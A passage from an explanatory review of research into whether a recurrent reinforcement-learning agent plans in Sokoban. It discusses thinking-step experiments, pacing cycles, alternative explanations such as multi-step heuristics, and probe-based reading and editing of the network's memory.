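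Bush and colleagues tested the effect of traps with 80 levels. These resemble the small room described earlier, except that the doorway containing the target opens onto a corridor of varying length, with the other box at the far end. They reasoned that the longer the corridor, the more time a searching agent would need to discover that it mustn't block the way.

| Corridor length in squares | Thinking steps needed to solve at least half the levels |
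|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

The agent failed every level with a 14-square corridor when given no thinking steps and solved them all when given five. This is some of the best behavioural evidence for look-ahead, because the team predicted the pattern and the levels differ in how far ahead the agent has to look. A signal that spread along the corridor without any weighing of plans would also take longer in a longer corridor, but the agent's delay is longer than the minimum travel time. Information can cross at least one square per layer, so it can cover four squares within the nine layers of a normal first move, yet the agent needed nine more layers to solve half of the four-square levels.

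In a larger set built on the same principle, the agent solved none of the 200 levels without thinking steps and the great majority with them. The set has 25 designs, each in eight orientations, so it is less varied than its size suggests. The improvement is still far larger than the gain of about 5% on medium levels, probably because every level in this set contains a trap that the agent falls into by default. Many medium levels either have no such trap or are too hard for the agent even with extra time.

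The order in which the agent places boxes on ordinary levels also suggests that extra time helps it avoid traps. Taufeeque and colleagues looked at medium levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but not without them. With the extra thinking time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps later, also took longer to place the second and third, and placed the fourth sooner. The earlier fourth box is unsurprising, because the team chose levels that the agent failed to finish without extra time. The delay to the first box is more informative, because an early box brings an immediate reward of 1, and delaying that reward makes sense only if doing so leads to something better later.

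### How the gain changes during training

Most of the gain from extra thinking time appears within the first 70 million of the two billion training steps. The agent is still mediocre at that stage, and even after 100 million steps it solves fewer than half of the medium levels. Bush and colleagues tested their own agent after every million of its first 50 million steps and found that the gain from five thinking steps rose along with how accurately probes could read the agent's future moves from its memory.

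How the gain changes later in training depends on the difficulty of the levels. In the first version of the replication, the gain kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones. In the revised version, it grows slightly until about 200 million steps, then plateaus on hard levels and slowly declines on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues measured the gain with eight thinking steps.

The gain could shrink because the agent plans less as it improves, since a network with enough practice could learn direct responses to situations it previously had to work out. It could also shrink because S(0) rises during training, which leaves fewer failures for extra time to correct. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest another possibility, that the agent gets better at judging when a medium level needs more thought and arranges the extra time itself. Its score without thinking steps would then already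 include some of the benefit, and the test would underestimate how much it relies on computation. Counting how often the agent stalls at successive stages of training would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Pacing

A DRC keeps its memory between moves, so it can continue a computation while it plays. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) reports results consistent with this from other convolutional LSTM agents. Agents with few layers per step seemed to compensate by continuing the computation over later steps, and they caught up early enough to perform well. In Sokoban, this works only if the moves made in the meantime do no harm, and the safest moves are those that leave every box where it is.

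The DRC(3,3) of Taufeeque and colleagues sometimes walks in a cycle and returns to its starting square without touching a box, leaving the board unchanged. They call this pacing and argue that the agent does it to gain time to compute. A DRC runs a fixed number of ticks per move, so pacing is one of the few ways this agent can get more computation before it commits to a push. Some other networks can adjust how many rounds of computation they run, though according to *Looped Actor* (2026) reinforcement learning has made little use of such methods.

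Pacing is notable because the agent pays for it. Each step costs 0.1, and every later reward arrives later and so counts for less. In a simplified example, suppose that a level takes thirty moves to solve, and count only the step penalties and the 11 points that the agent earns on the last move, 1 for the final box and 10 for finishing. With the discount factor of 0.97, solving the level straight away has a return of 2.55. Pacing for six steps first reduces this to 1.57. Failing, and using all 120 steps, gives −3.25. If *p* is the chance of solving the level without pacing and *p′* the chance after it, pacing pays only if

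p′ / p > (2.55 + 3.25) / (1.57 + 3.25) ≈ 1.2.

To be worthwhile, six steps of pacing thus have to raise the chance of success by about a fifth, for example from 50% to 60%. If the chance is already above about 83%, an increase that large is impossible. The trained agent solves 99.3% of unfiltered levels, the kind it trained on, so pacing for this long on every level would clearly lose reward. Shorter cycles lose less reward, but two billion steps of training should still have discouraged pacing unless it helped on the levels where the agent did it. The smaller penalty of 0.01 would hardly change the required improvement, because it also reduces the reward lost by failing.

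Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 cycles on medium levels after merging overlapping ones. Most began in the first five steps of a level. Extra computation is most useful then, because the agent has the most left to work out and hasn't yet made a mistake it can't undo. Some later cycles are unrelated to computation. Once a level has become unsolvable, the DRC often walks in cycles until time runs out.

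If the agent paces to gain time, it should pace less when it gets that time in advance. As expected, six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the cycles that would otherwise have occurred in the first five steps. This reduction also helps explain why thinking steps improved returns on so many levels that the agent could already solve. The remaining quarter may include accidental cycles, or cases where six steps weren't enough.

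In a second experiment, just as the agent was about to start a cycle of N steps, the team made it take N thinking steps instead. Since a cycle leaves the board unchanged, the agent faced the same board either way after N steps. In at least 60% of levels, its play was then identical for at least 30 steps, the median length of a full solution on the ordinary training levels. According to *Pacing Outside the Box*, 82.39% of cycles disappeared when the agent received the same amount of thinking time. The 2025 revision kept the number of cycles and the figures of 75% and 60%.

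The replacement experiment is stronger evidence than the first because each wait lasts as long as the cycle it replaces. Standing still for that time usually leads to the same play, so the walking itself is mostly unnecessary. But the 60% figure would be more informative with a baseline, because some levels have only one sensible way to proceed, and the agent might have played them identically after a single thinking step. The experiment also doesn't show what the network does while it waits. It might be planning, or only running a slow heuristic.

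For the revised paper, Taufeeque and colleagues trained new DRC(3,3) agents for 800 million steps with a fifth action, standing still. The penalty for moving was always 0.1, while the penalty for standing still was 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1, depending on the agent. Agents stood still more often when the penalty for it was lower, while the total number of steps spent waiting or walking in cycles stayed roughly constant. If cycles were only navigation errors, standing still shouldn't replace them. The team excluded cycles after the agent had placed its last box, so that unsolvable levels wouldn't distort the count.

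The constant total is the most persuasive part of the result, because it suggests that the agents were aiming for a certain amount of delay and got it with the least loss of reward. However, their success on medium levels ranged from about 70% down to 60%, a difference twice as large as the entire gain from extra thinking time. The team treats these rates as similar, but a weaker agent might delay for other reasons.

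The ResNet is a poor control for testing whether the DRC uses cycles to compute. It has no memory, so it computes the same policy whenever it returns to the same board. If it always takes the most probable action, one cycle will trap it until time runs out. If it samples its actions, it can escape only by chance. Training therefore strongly discourages cycles in the ResNet for a reason that doesn't apply to the DRC, and we would expect the ResNet to cycle less whether or not the DRC used its cycles to compute.

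DRC(1,1) is a better comparison because it has memory but computes only one layer per move. It also paces at the start of levels, and thinking steps removed more than 60% of its cycles. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that more of its cycles are accidental, which would fit its weaker play. A network with so little computation per move might need more than six extra steps, so some of the remaining cycles could also serve to gain more time.

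## Why extra time could help an agent that does not plan

Extra time can help a network even when it has no actions to choose between and so can't be planning. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained recurrent networks on strings of 0s and 1s. Each digit of the answer is 1 if the string up to that point contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Networks trained on 32-digit strings solved only a quarter to a third of 40-digit strings when they ran for about as many iterations as in training. With more iterations, they could solve more than 90% of longer strings.

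The DRC gained nearly five percentage points on medium levels from six thinking steps, but it too may have used the time for something other than planning. Several rival explanations could account for the gain, and more than one may be true.

### Hasty moves

One early push can make a Sokoban level unsolvable, and an agent can't push anything during its thinking steps. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that the agent sometimes finds a greedy solution for some of the boxes and carries it out immediately. Acting this quickly may be sensible, because the agent loses some reward at every step. An agent that solves most levels quickly could earn more on average than one that always stops to think, even if it occasionally makes a level unsolvable.

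A delay helps only because the network's memory changes in the meantime. If an experimenter froze the memory during the wait, the agent would face the same board with the same memory afterwards, and so would choose each move with the same probability as before. Haste can therefore explain why the change comes too late in normal play, but not what the change consists of.

Haste also can't explain much on a typical level. Without thinking steps, the agent places its first box after step six on average. By its seventh move it has run 63 layers of computation, as many as an agent that waits for six steps runs before its first move. Thinking steps also lead the agent to place all four boxes sooner on average, and just avoiding hasty moves wouldn't speed it up.

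These averages could hide many hasty mistakes. The push that makes a level unsolvable may come well before any box reaches a target, as in the small room with the doorway, where it is the first push. On levels that the agent solves only with thinking steps, it does place its first box later than it would otherwise. A* search could identify the push that makes each of these levels unsolvable in normal play. If haste is the main problem, that push should usually come within the first six steps, and thinking steps inserted just before it should help as much as thinking steps at the start. Nobody seems to have run either test.

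### A blank memory

At the start of a level, the DRC's memory contains nothing about the board. Most of its training moves come later in a level, after many memory updates, so its weights may suit those later memory states better. The first few moves could then be poor only because the network isn't yet in its usual state. Taufeeque and colleagues excluded the first five steps of each level from their probes' training data because they thought the network's activity might be noisy while it worked out a strategy.

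A blank memory at the start of a level may contribute to the gain from thinking steps, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. If the agent only needed time to build up its memory, it should need about the same number of steps on every level. But in the corridor levels of Bush and colleagues, the agent needed more thinking steps when the corridor was longer. A fully connected LSTM also starts each level with a blank memory, and it gained nothing from waiting. Thinking steps can also replace some of the cycles that the DRC walks later in a level, when its memory is no longer blank.

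An easy control would be to fill the network's memory without giving it time to work on the level. The experimenter could average the memory after six thinking steps over thousands of levels, then start each new level from that average. The average would contain hardly any information about the new level, so if the agent still gained nearly five points, warming up would be enough to explain the improvement. There seems to be no published result from such a test.

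Another control, which takes more compute, would change the training. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) ran a maze-solving network for a random number of iterations, then trained it to reach the solution starting from the resulting memory. This discourages a network from relying on how many iterations it has run. If a DRC trained from many different starting memories still gained from thinking steps, the gain couldn't be due to starting with a blank memory.

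Testing this explanation by checking whether the memory has stopped changing would be a mistake. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) ran one of Bansal and colleagues' networks for more than 3,000 iterations. On 98 of 100 mazes of 59 by 59 squares, its memory ended up alternating between two states, yet the network solved every maze of that size in their tests.

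### The time information takes to travel

The DRC's filters move information one square per layer, so the network may need time to combine facts from different parts of the board. *NeuralSolver* (Esteves, Vasco and Melo, 2024) shows this in a close relative of the DRC, a convolutional LSTM that takes a maze as input and outputs only the next move towards the goal. After training on mazes up to 15 squares wide, it chose correctly on mazes 129 squares wide. In one example, the network's output remains uncertain until the tenth iteration, when the memory around the agent's square has reached its final value and the network assigns high probability to moving down.

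A DRC(3,3) can take the whole board into account before its first move. In the replication, the layers cover nine squares, the encoder adds about three more, and the output head reads every square. But the agent may still need more time to work out that one box blocks the player's way to another.

Pool-and-inject should reduce the need to wait, because it sends every square a summary of the whole board. That summary could signal to a distant square that some box isn't yet on a target, but it would convey the shape of a route poorly. Guez and colleagues trained a DRC without pool-and-inject but didn't report how much it gained from thinking steps. If the main limit is the time information takes to cross the board, that version should gain more than the full one.

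With 27 layers and filters four squares wide, the ResNet can carry information across the board several times in a single pass, yet it solves fewer medium levels than the DRC does without thinking steps. This is evidence that a wide view isn't enough, but it isn't conclusive, because the networks differ in many other ways. Schwarzschild and colleagues made a closer comparison on their strings of digits, using feed-forward networks with as wide a view as a recurrent network running for 16 iterations. The recurrent network did much better, so its improvement with time couldn't have come from a wider view alone.

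In mazes, though, a wider view helped a lot. Schwarzschild and colleagues tried dilated filters, which take input from squares spaced farther apart and so cover a larger area per layer. At a depth of 36 layers, this more than doubled the share of larger mazes that the recurrent network solved, from 23% to 50.5%, although they call the improvements from dilation slight.

The results on the corridor levels also fit a travelling signal. The agent needed one thinking step for a four-square corridor and three for a fourteen-square one. Since each thinking step is a block of nine layers, the ten extra squares took somewhere between 9 and 27 extra layers, or 0.9 to 2.7 layers per square. A signal needs one layer per square to travel one way and two to go to the end and back. Both rates fall within that range, so the data can't distinguish between them. They also can't rule out a planner, whose calculations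 would have to travel across the grid too. Training a DRC with dilated filters and measuring its thinking-time gain would show how much of the delay is travel, but no one seems to have done this.

### Rules that take several rounds

A travelling signal must carry something useful, which could be the results of a simple rule. Taufeeque and colleagues write that they "cannot rule out" such multi-step heuristics.

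Dead-end filling, a method for solving mazes, is a good example. It fills in every open square that has only one open neighbour, except the start and the goal, then repeats this rule on what is left until nothing changes. In this small maze, S is the start, G the goal and # a wall. Each number gives the round in which the rule fills that square, and dots are squares that stay open.

```
S · · # 1
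# # · # 2
· · · 4 3
· # # # #
· · G 2 1
```

In the first round, the rule fills the last square of each dead end. Each round then shortens them by one square, until only the route from S to G remains after four rounds. An agent that reached the central junction after two rounds would see open squares to its left and right and could easily go the wrong way. After four rounds, it could only go left. Extra time therefore helps this agent, and mazes with longer dead ends take more rounds. Once the longest dead end is full, more time makes no difference.

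The rule for each square depends only on its neighbours, so a convolutional network could carry out one round per layer. The same rule works on a maze of any size. The open squares that remain may amount to a plan, since they form a route that can guide the agent, but the method finds this route without evaluating any alternative or predicting where a move would lead.

The rule cannot choose between routes when a loop gives the maze more than one. Removing the wall at the right-hand end of the fourth row creates two routes from S to G, each ten moves long. The rule then fills the two squares in the top right corner and stops, leaving both routes open. It would leave both open even if one were far longer, however many rounds it ran. A search that compared routes would choose the shorter one.

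Recurrent networks can learn a method very similar to dead-end filling. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks to output the correct route through nine-by-nine mazes, then tested them on thirteen-by-thirteen ones. Networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the larger mazes, and over 70% when given five more iterations at test time. In one example, the output showed two routes leaving the same square after four iterations, and only the correct one by the seventh. Dead-end filling would also leave both routes open until it had filled the wrong one, so this output does not show that the network was weighing two options, even though it looks that way.

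The early networks got worse if they ran for too many iterations. Bansal and colleagues call this overthinking. They reduced it by feeding the maze in again at every iteration, as the DRC does with its board, and by training from partly finished solutions. After training on nine-by-nine mazes, their network solved mazes as large as 201 by 201.

Knutson and colleagues then compared this network's answers with those of dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, many with loops. The answers agreed 98.8% of the time, including many cases where both were wrong. When a maze contained a loop, the network usually left the whole loop in its answer, and running it for more than 30 iterations didn't help.

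The network doesn't match dead-end filling perfectly. Every training maze began at a dead end, and when Knutson and colleagues let the start have several open neighbours, the network's accuracy on nine-by-nine mazes fell from 100% to 72%. Dead-end filling would have solved all of these mazes. Knutson and colleagues also retrained the network on mazes that included some with loops. Even a few loops improved its overall accuracy considerably, but it got worse at solving larger mazes, and its answers no longer matched any method they could identify.

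The original network does well on all three proposed behavioural signs of planning. It trained on only 50,000 mazes, out of more than 500 million possible layouts of that size. It solved mazes with hundreds of times the area of its training mazes, and it did better with more time. A strict behaviourist could call it a planner, but its mistakes on loops suggest that it doesn't compare routes. It learned from correct answers, which the DRC never received, so it doesn't prove that learning from reward would produce such a rule.

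Sokoban has rules of the same kind. One starts by marking every target. It then marks any square from which a single push would move a box onto a marked square, provided the player has room behind the box, and repeats this step until no new marks appear. After that, a box on an unmarked square can never reach a target, so the agent should never push one there. This rule generalises the warnings about corners and walls. It takes more rounds on larger boards and ignores the other boxes.

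The marking rule wouldn't save an agent from the doorway trap, because the doorway is a target and so has a mark. Another simple rule would, in which a signal spreads from the player one square per round and the agent deals first with the box the signal reaches last. With too little time, the signal never reaches the box at the end of the corridor, so the agent pushes the near box and blocks the doorway. With more time, the agent goes to the far box first. This rule needs more rounds in longer corridors, which matches the pattern Bush and colleagues found.

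An experimenter could test this rule with similar levels in which placing the far box first would block the near one. An agent using the rule would do worse on these levels with extra time, while a good planner would do better or the same. Nobody appears to have tried this. Even a clear result would exclude only one rule, and someone could always propose a more complicated one.

The rules also become harder to distinguish from planning as they improve. A rule that checks whether pushing a box into a doorway would cut off the player has to predict the board after the push. Value iteration is a planning algorithm, even though it only passes numbers between neighbouring states. Multi-step heuristics are therefore the hardest alternative explanation to exclude by behaviour alone, and researchers have had to look inside the network to see what it computes.

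### Switching to a better stored policy

An agent might also use extra time to switch from one habit to another. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) study when learning from reward would favour actions that change only the agent's internal state. They start from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning task, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, rewards and a discount factor.

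A thought MDP adds to an ordinary MDP a set of thought states, a set of thought actions and a rule for how thought actions change the thought state. At each step, the agent's policy selects either an ordinary action or a thought action, based on the environment state *s* and the thought state *τ* (tau). An ordinary action changes only *s* and may bring a reward. A thought action changes only *τ* and brings no reward, but it still takes one step, so every later reward counts for less.

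Hanna and Corrado give an example with ten environment states in a row and a reward at the right-hand end. Number the states 1 to 10, and suppose that entering state 10 brings a reward of 1. The agent starts with two stored policies. In thought state τ₀ it always moves left, away from the reward, and in τ₁ it always moves right. One thought action switches it from τ₀ to τ₁. With a discount factor of 0.9, the possible returns for an agent in τ₀ are:

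| State | Keep moving left | Think once, then move right | Move right immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.387 | 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.430 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590 | 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.9² = 0.81 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

Policy iteration trains the agent. It calculates the value of the current policy in every state, then switches each state to whichever action looks best, assuming the agent follows the old policy afterwards. At first, moving one step right from state 1 looks worthless, because the agent would still be in τ₀ and would go left again. Thinking is worth 0.387, so the agent learns to think. It learns to think in every other state up to 8 for the same reason. In state 9, a single move right earns the full reward, so thinking isn't worth the delay.

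In the next round, the agent can rely on its new behaviour in state 9, so moving right from state 8 is now worth 0.9, and thinking is worth 0.81. If the agent keeps its current choice whenever two options are equally good, it stops thinking in one more state each round. After four rounds, it moves right directly from states 6 to 9 and still thinks in states 1 to 5. After nine rounds, it no longer thinks in any state.

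Thinking helps here, even though the agent never looks ahead, because the agent already has a better policy that it isn't using. Hanna and Corrado prove that policy iteration replaces an ordinary action with a thought action only if the agent's existing policy has a higher expected return from the new thought state than from the old one.

They also prove that an optimal policy never thinks. If it thought *k* times before acting, its value would be γ^k times the value it had once it stopped thinking. It could do better by immediately taking the action it would eventually choose. This proof assumes that the policy can store the right action for every combination of environment state and thought state. The DRC has far too few parameters to do that for every Sokoban board, so thinking might remain useful however long it trained.

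The DRC's memory corresponds to the thought state, and a thinking step changes the memory without changing the board. Extra thinking steps might move the network from a greedy habit to a more careful one. Hanna and Corrado don't propose this as an account of the DRC, and they cite Bush and colleagues' evidence that the DRC plans. Unlike a thought state, the DRC's memory also changes during ordinary moves.

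The changes in the thinking-time gain during training fit the ten-state example fairly well. The gain eventually shrinks on medium levels but not on hard ones, just as the agent in the example stops thinking near the reward while it still thinks farther away. But the other possible causes of the shrinking gain fit just as well, including a planner that gradually learns direct responses to easier levels.

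This explanation does not easily account for the relation between waiting time and difficulty. Switching between two habits should take about as long on any level, yet levels with longer solutions tend to need more thinking steps. A series of switches could take longer, but the network would then need some way to tell which levels needed more. Starting each level from an average memory would test both this explanation and the blank-memory one. If the wait only puts the network into a careful mode, an average of many careful memories might do the same, whereas averaging would erase a plan for one particular level. If the average memory produced none of the gain from waiting, the network must have used the wait to work on the level itself.

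### The choice of test levels

The network used to select the medium levels had no memory and as little computation as any DRC can have, so the selection favoured levels on which a quick response fails. Extra computation may therefore help more on these levels than on Sokoban levels in general.

The filter can't have created the gain, because the agent plays the same levels with and without thinking steps. The gain isn't just the result of disturbing the network, either. The DRC solves about three quarters of medium levels without thinking steps, so if the steps changed outcomes at random, they would turn about three successes into failures for every failure they turned into a success. The actual ratio was roughly the reverse. The 200 trap levels of Bush and colleagues don't allow this check, because the agent solved none of them without thinking steps and its score could only rise.

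The public Sokoban collections are better than unfiltered levels for measuring how much the filter matters. No network filtered the collections, whereas the trained agent already solves 99.3% of the unfiltered levels and could gain at most 0.7 percentage points there. Taufeeque and colleagues report results for 1,164 levels in 23 collections. Their network solved 268 without thinking steps and 290 with the best number of steps for each collection, a gain of 1.9 points. Many of these levels are far too hard for the network. On the five collections where it did best, it solved 182 of 276 levels without thinking steps and 192 with them, a gain of 3.6 points.

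Both figures suggest that extra time helps on unfiltered levels, though perhaps by less than on the medium set. Choosing the best waiting time makes the network look slightly better than it is, and the comparison is rough because these collections differ from the training levels in size and style. A cleaner test would use new levels from the original generator, grouped by the length of A*'s shortest solution. Using a weaker DRC from earlier in training would leave more room for improvement. No one seems to have published such a test.

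### Pacing and indecision

An agent might walk in a cycle because its preference between two routes is so close to even that small changes in its memory reverse it. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a level with two routes in which the agent walks three steps to the right and then turns back. Under this explanation, thinking steps would give the preference time to settle, so the cycles would disappear, as they would if the agent were cycling deliberately to gain time.

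But when the routes are equal, the agent has no good reason to turn back. If both are *n* moves long from the start, then after three steps to the right it has *n* − 3 moves left on that side and *n* + 3 on the other. Turning back adds six moves, or 0.6 in step penalties. A sensible agent would do so only if it now judged the other route to be better by more than that. An agent that turns back has therefore either made a mistake or worked out something new on the way. In the second case, it may not have intended to gain time, and may simply have set off before it had finished computing.

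The experiments with standing still suggest that the agent delays deliberately, because an agent that had chosen one route and then changed its mind would have no reason to stand still instead of moving in cycles. However, training could have taught an undecided agent to stand still until its preference settled, in which case indecision would differ little from using time to compute.

Walking might also trigger a stored policy. Hanna and Corrado trained agents on a small grid to visit one corner and then the opposite one. Some could output symbols that had no effect on the grid but that earlier training had linked to particular corners. These agents learned fastest, and a trained one output the symbol for each corner before walking there. Hanna and Corrado were surprised that agents without the symbols could also learn the task, though more slowly. Those agents could apparently learn it because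 two or three moves in one direction could trigger the same policy.

Pacing might change the DRC's behaviour in a similar way. But replacing a cycle with thinking steps usually left its later play unchanged, so triggers could matter only on the levels where its play did change.

An experimenter could test for indecision by building levels with two equal routes, then lengthening one route slightly without making the puzzle harder. If the agent paces because it can't decide between the routes, it should pace much less on the uneven levels. If it paces to gain time, the change should have little effect on its pacing. Nobody seems to have run this test either.

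### Explanations and criteria

Most of these explanations concern only waiting or pacing, but the case for planning also rests on fast learning and on success with new and harder problems. Multi-step heuristics are the only alternative explanation that could plausibly account for all three signs by itself.

| Explanation | Learns from little data | Copes with new and harder problems | Does better with extra time |
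|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Yes, once the agent has learned how to plan | Yes, if its learned estimates still hold | Yes, within the limits of its training |
| Hasty moves | No | No | Partly, but the memory must also change |
| Blank memory | No | No | Yes, by about the same delay on every level |
| Travel time | No | Partly, on larger boards | Yes, with longer delays for longer routes |
| Multi-step heuristic | Yes, if the rule is easy to learn | Yes, wherever the rule still works | Yes, until the rule has nothing left to change |
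| Switching to a better stored policy | Only if useful policies already exist | Only if one of them suits the new problem | Yes, probably after a few steps |
| Choice of test levels | No | Could distort comparisons between networks | Could enlarge a gain but not create one |
| Indecision between routes | No | No | Could explain some pacing, but not the extra levels solved |

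## What the networks turned out to be doing inside

A planner and a network that applies multi-step heuristics can pass the same behavioural tests, but they should compute different things when choosing a move. A planner has to represent moves it hasn't made yet and judge them by their consequences. Two groups have looked for such representations in the memory of trained DRCs.

### Reading future moves from the memory

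Bush and colleagues first guessed what a plan might look like in a network with a separate memory for each square. They gave every square of the board two labels. The agent label is the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. The box label is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either label is "never" if the agent won't make that kind of move there again before the level ends. The team could fill in the labels only after watching the agent play the level to the end.

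In the small room with the doorway, the box labels under the correct solution are "right" for the middle of the room and the square in front of the doorway, "down" for the far box's square, and "never" for all the others. The doorway's agent label depends on how well the agent plays, because an agent that solves the level walks through the doorway, while one that blocks it with the near box never steps there.

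The probes are linear classifiers. For each possible label *k*, a probe computes a score

l_k = w_k · g,

where *g* is the list of 32 numbers in one layer's cell state for a square, and *w_k* is a list of 32 weights that the probe learns for that label. The probe predicts the label with the highest score. Five labels need only 160 weights, so the probe can't do much planning of its own. The team trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. For comparison, they trained similar probes on the board itself.

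Most squares have the label "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore used macro F1. The F1 score for one label combines how many of the probe's predictions of that label are correct with how many of the label's true cases it finds. Macro F1 is the average over all five labels, so the rare directions count as much as "never". Averaging the scores they list for the second layer gives these results:

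| What the probe predicts | What it can see | From the network's memory | From the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent label | One square | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Agent label | Three-by-three patch | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Box label | One square | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Box label | Three-by-three patch | 0.95 | 0.52 |

Giving the linear probe a wider view roughly doubles its scores from the board but hardly changes its scores from the memory. The network therefore seems to store information about each square's future in that square's own memory. The board is a weak baseline, because a linear probe can't extract much from a few raw squares. The table shows that the network has computed a good deal about its future moves, but not how it did so.

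The team also tested whether the network stores an ordered list of moves. They trained much larger probes on a layer's whole cell state to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These did only slightly better than similar probes trained on the board. The plan is apparently a map of arrows, which can leave out the order of the pushes. In the doorway level, pushing the near box first and pushing the far box first would give the same box arrows, although only one of them works.

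### Fifteen extra ticks

Bush and colleagues next gave the agent five thinking steps (15 ticks) and read the map after each tick. Over 1,000 episodes, macro F1 rose with the number of ticks in all three layers. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque and colleagues found much the same in their own DRC. With more thinking steps, their probe marked more squares, and the chains of arrows leading away from boxes grew longer.

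F1 measures how well the map matches what the agent does later, so a bad plan would score perfectly if the agent carried it out. The rising score therefore shows that the network is settling on a course of action. Bush and colleagues treat it as a sign that the plan is getting better, but the evidence that this course is often a better one comes from the extra levels the network solves.

In the maps for five examples with 14-square corridors, the agent's path after the third tick leads straight into the near box, a push that would block the entrance. Over the following ticks, a second path grows backwards from the far end of the corridor. When it reaches the entrance, the first path changes, and the agent later pushes the near box out of the way. This counts against the simple rule in which a signal spreads out from the player and the agent deals first with the box the signal reaches last,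 because the second path grows towards the player.

Probe accuracy and the gain from thinking time also rose together over the first 50 million training steps. Bush and colleagues call the correlation strong and take it as a sign that the agent uses these maps to plan. But a network improves at almost everything early in training, so the two could rise together even if neither depended on the other. Changing the maps and watching what the agent does is a better test of whether it uses them.

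### Changing the map

A probe's weights also provide a way to edit the memory. To make the network represent label *k* at a square, Bush and colleagues added the weights for that label to the square's cell state:

g′ = g + w_k.

The team built two kinds of level, each with a short route and a long one. In the first, the agent has to walk to the part of the board that holds the boxes. In the second, it has to push a box to a target. Without interference, the agent takes the short route. The team added "never" along the short route at every step, and marked one square of the long route with the direction to take. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Each kind had 200 levels, made from 25 designs in eight orientations.

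As a baseline, they repeated the experiment with random weights of similar size. The table gives the average success rate over five trained probes and five random ones:

| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probes | Agent's route, random | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

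The random baselines are surprisingly high. For the agent's route, their standard deviations are between 33 and 38 percentage points, so some random edits must have worked very often and others hardly ever. Disturbing the memory along the short route may be enough to make the agent avoid it, whatever the disturbance represents. The trained probes still did far better, and their results varied little. The contrast is clearest for the box's route in the third layer, where edits worked 80.6% of the time with trained probes and 4.1% with random ones.

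In another version, the team left out the "never" labels and marked only the long route. Success fell in both kinds of level, but much more for the agent's route. The very high success rates for that route therefore depended heavily on closing off the alternative, and an agent would also take the long way round if it met a real wall. The box results are lower but are better evidence that the arrows themselves steer the agent. One arrow was often enough, and the network computed the rest of the route.

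Bush and colleagues also edited the agent's memory on the 200 trap levels that it always fails without thinking steps. They marked the corridor entrance as a square the agent would step onto, which the network normally works out only with extra time. This edit worked well in the second layer, and the agent solved levels it would otherwise have failed. Marking which way to push the near box did no better than a random edit in that layer, but in the third layer it worked much better than the edit to the agent's path. The team infers that the network detects conflicts between its plans in the second layer or on the way to the third.

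### The condition that rests on examples

Bush and colleagues set three conditions for planning. The probes measure whether the agent forms plans, and the interventions measure whether those plans guide its behaviour. The evidence for the remaining condition, that the agent evaluates its plans, consists mainly of examples.

They show five levels in which the map first contains a route that can't work and then a different one, and five in which it first shows two boxes going to the same target and then one of them going elsewhere. They also added walls during play, and in all five examples the route on the map changed to go round the new wall. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the map changed in three of five examples. They made these levels by hand so that the plans would be easy to see, and they don't count how often the same thing happens on ordinary levels.

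Watching a route disappear doesn't show whether the network predicted that the route would fail or a local rule erased arrows next to an obstacle. When the team removed the agent from the board, the network still drew routes from boxes to targets, although there was nobody to push the boxes. This suggests that the network has a general procedure for connecting boxes to targets, but that the procedure doesn't always check what the agent can do.

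The trap-level interventions come closer to measuring evaluation. When the experimenters marked the entrance in the network's memory as part of the agent's path, the agent often stopped making the push that would block the entrance. But this tests only one kind of conflict, and the experimenters supplied the fact that the network normally takes longest to compute.

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave AI research agents the same question and a trained agent to study. Their system, Station, recovered 75.8% of the 2025 findings, including more of the probing results than of the causal ones. Rival systems found little besides probing results.

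### Clear signs of a plan, weaker signs of search

Taufeeque and colleagues used their probes to try to change individual moves to any other direction, a harder test than steering the agent onto a reasonable alternative route. Editing the box arrows worked 43.7% of the time on average, or 77.8% if they counted a success when any of the three alternative directions worked. For the agent arrows, the figures were 7.1% and 20.7%.

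The two measures differed partly because the network often did not follow an arrow that would push a box somewhere it could never leave. The network could have overridden these arrows by evaluating the consequences, or just by applying a stored rule about walls and corners.

The network also replaced poor plans when it could. On an almost empty level, the team forced it to follow a winding route for four steps. Once the team stopped interfering, the network switched to a route with fewer turns.

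The probe results convinced the team that the DRC has a plan that causes its actions, but provided "very little evidence in favor of search". The team looked for multiple plans held in memory at once and for a stored value for each, and found neither. A probe could read the network's overall value estimate almost perfectly, but probably by counting the squares the agent was going to step on. Another probe could not reliably detect pacing, so if the agent paces to gain time, it apparently does so without clearly representing that it is walking in a cycle.

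Taufeeque and colleagues also considered the network's behaviour and judged that the evidence strongly suggested a search, though they couldn't rule out multi-step heuristics. Bush and colleagues favoured search too, describing the same kind of network as performing something like a bidirectional search, which works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. But neither group had worked out how the network chose its routes. A map that changes from one route to another might come from a search or from a procedure that repairs a single plan. Finding out which required tracing how the network draws and erases the arrows.

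### Path channels

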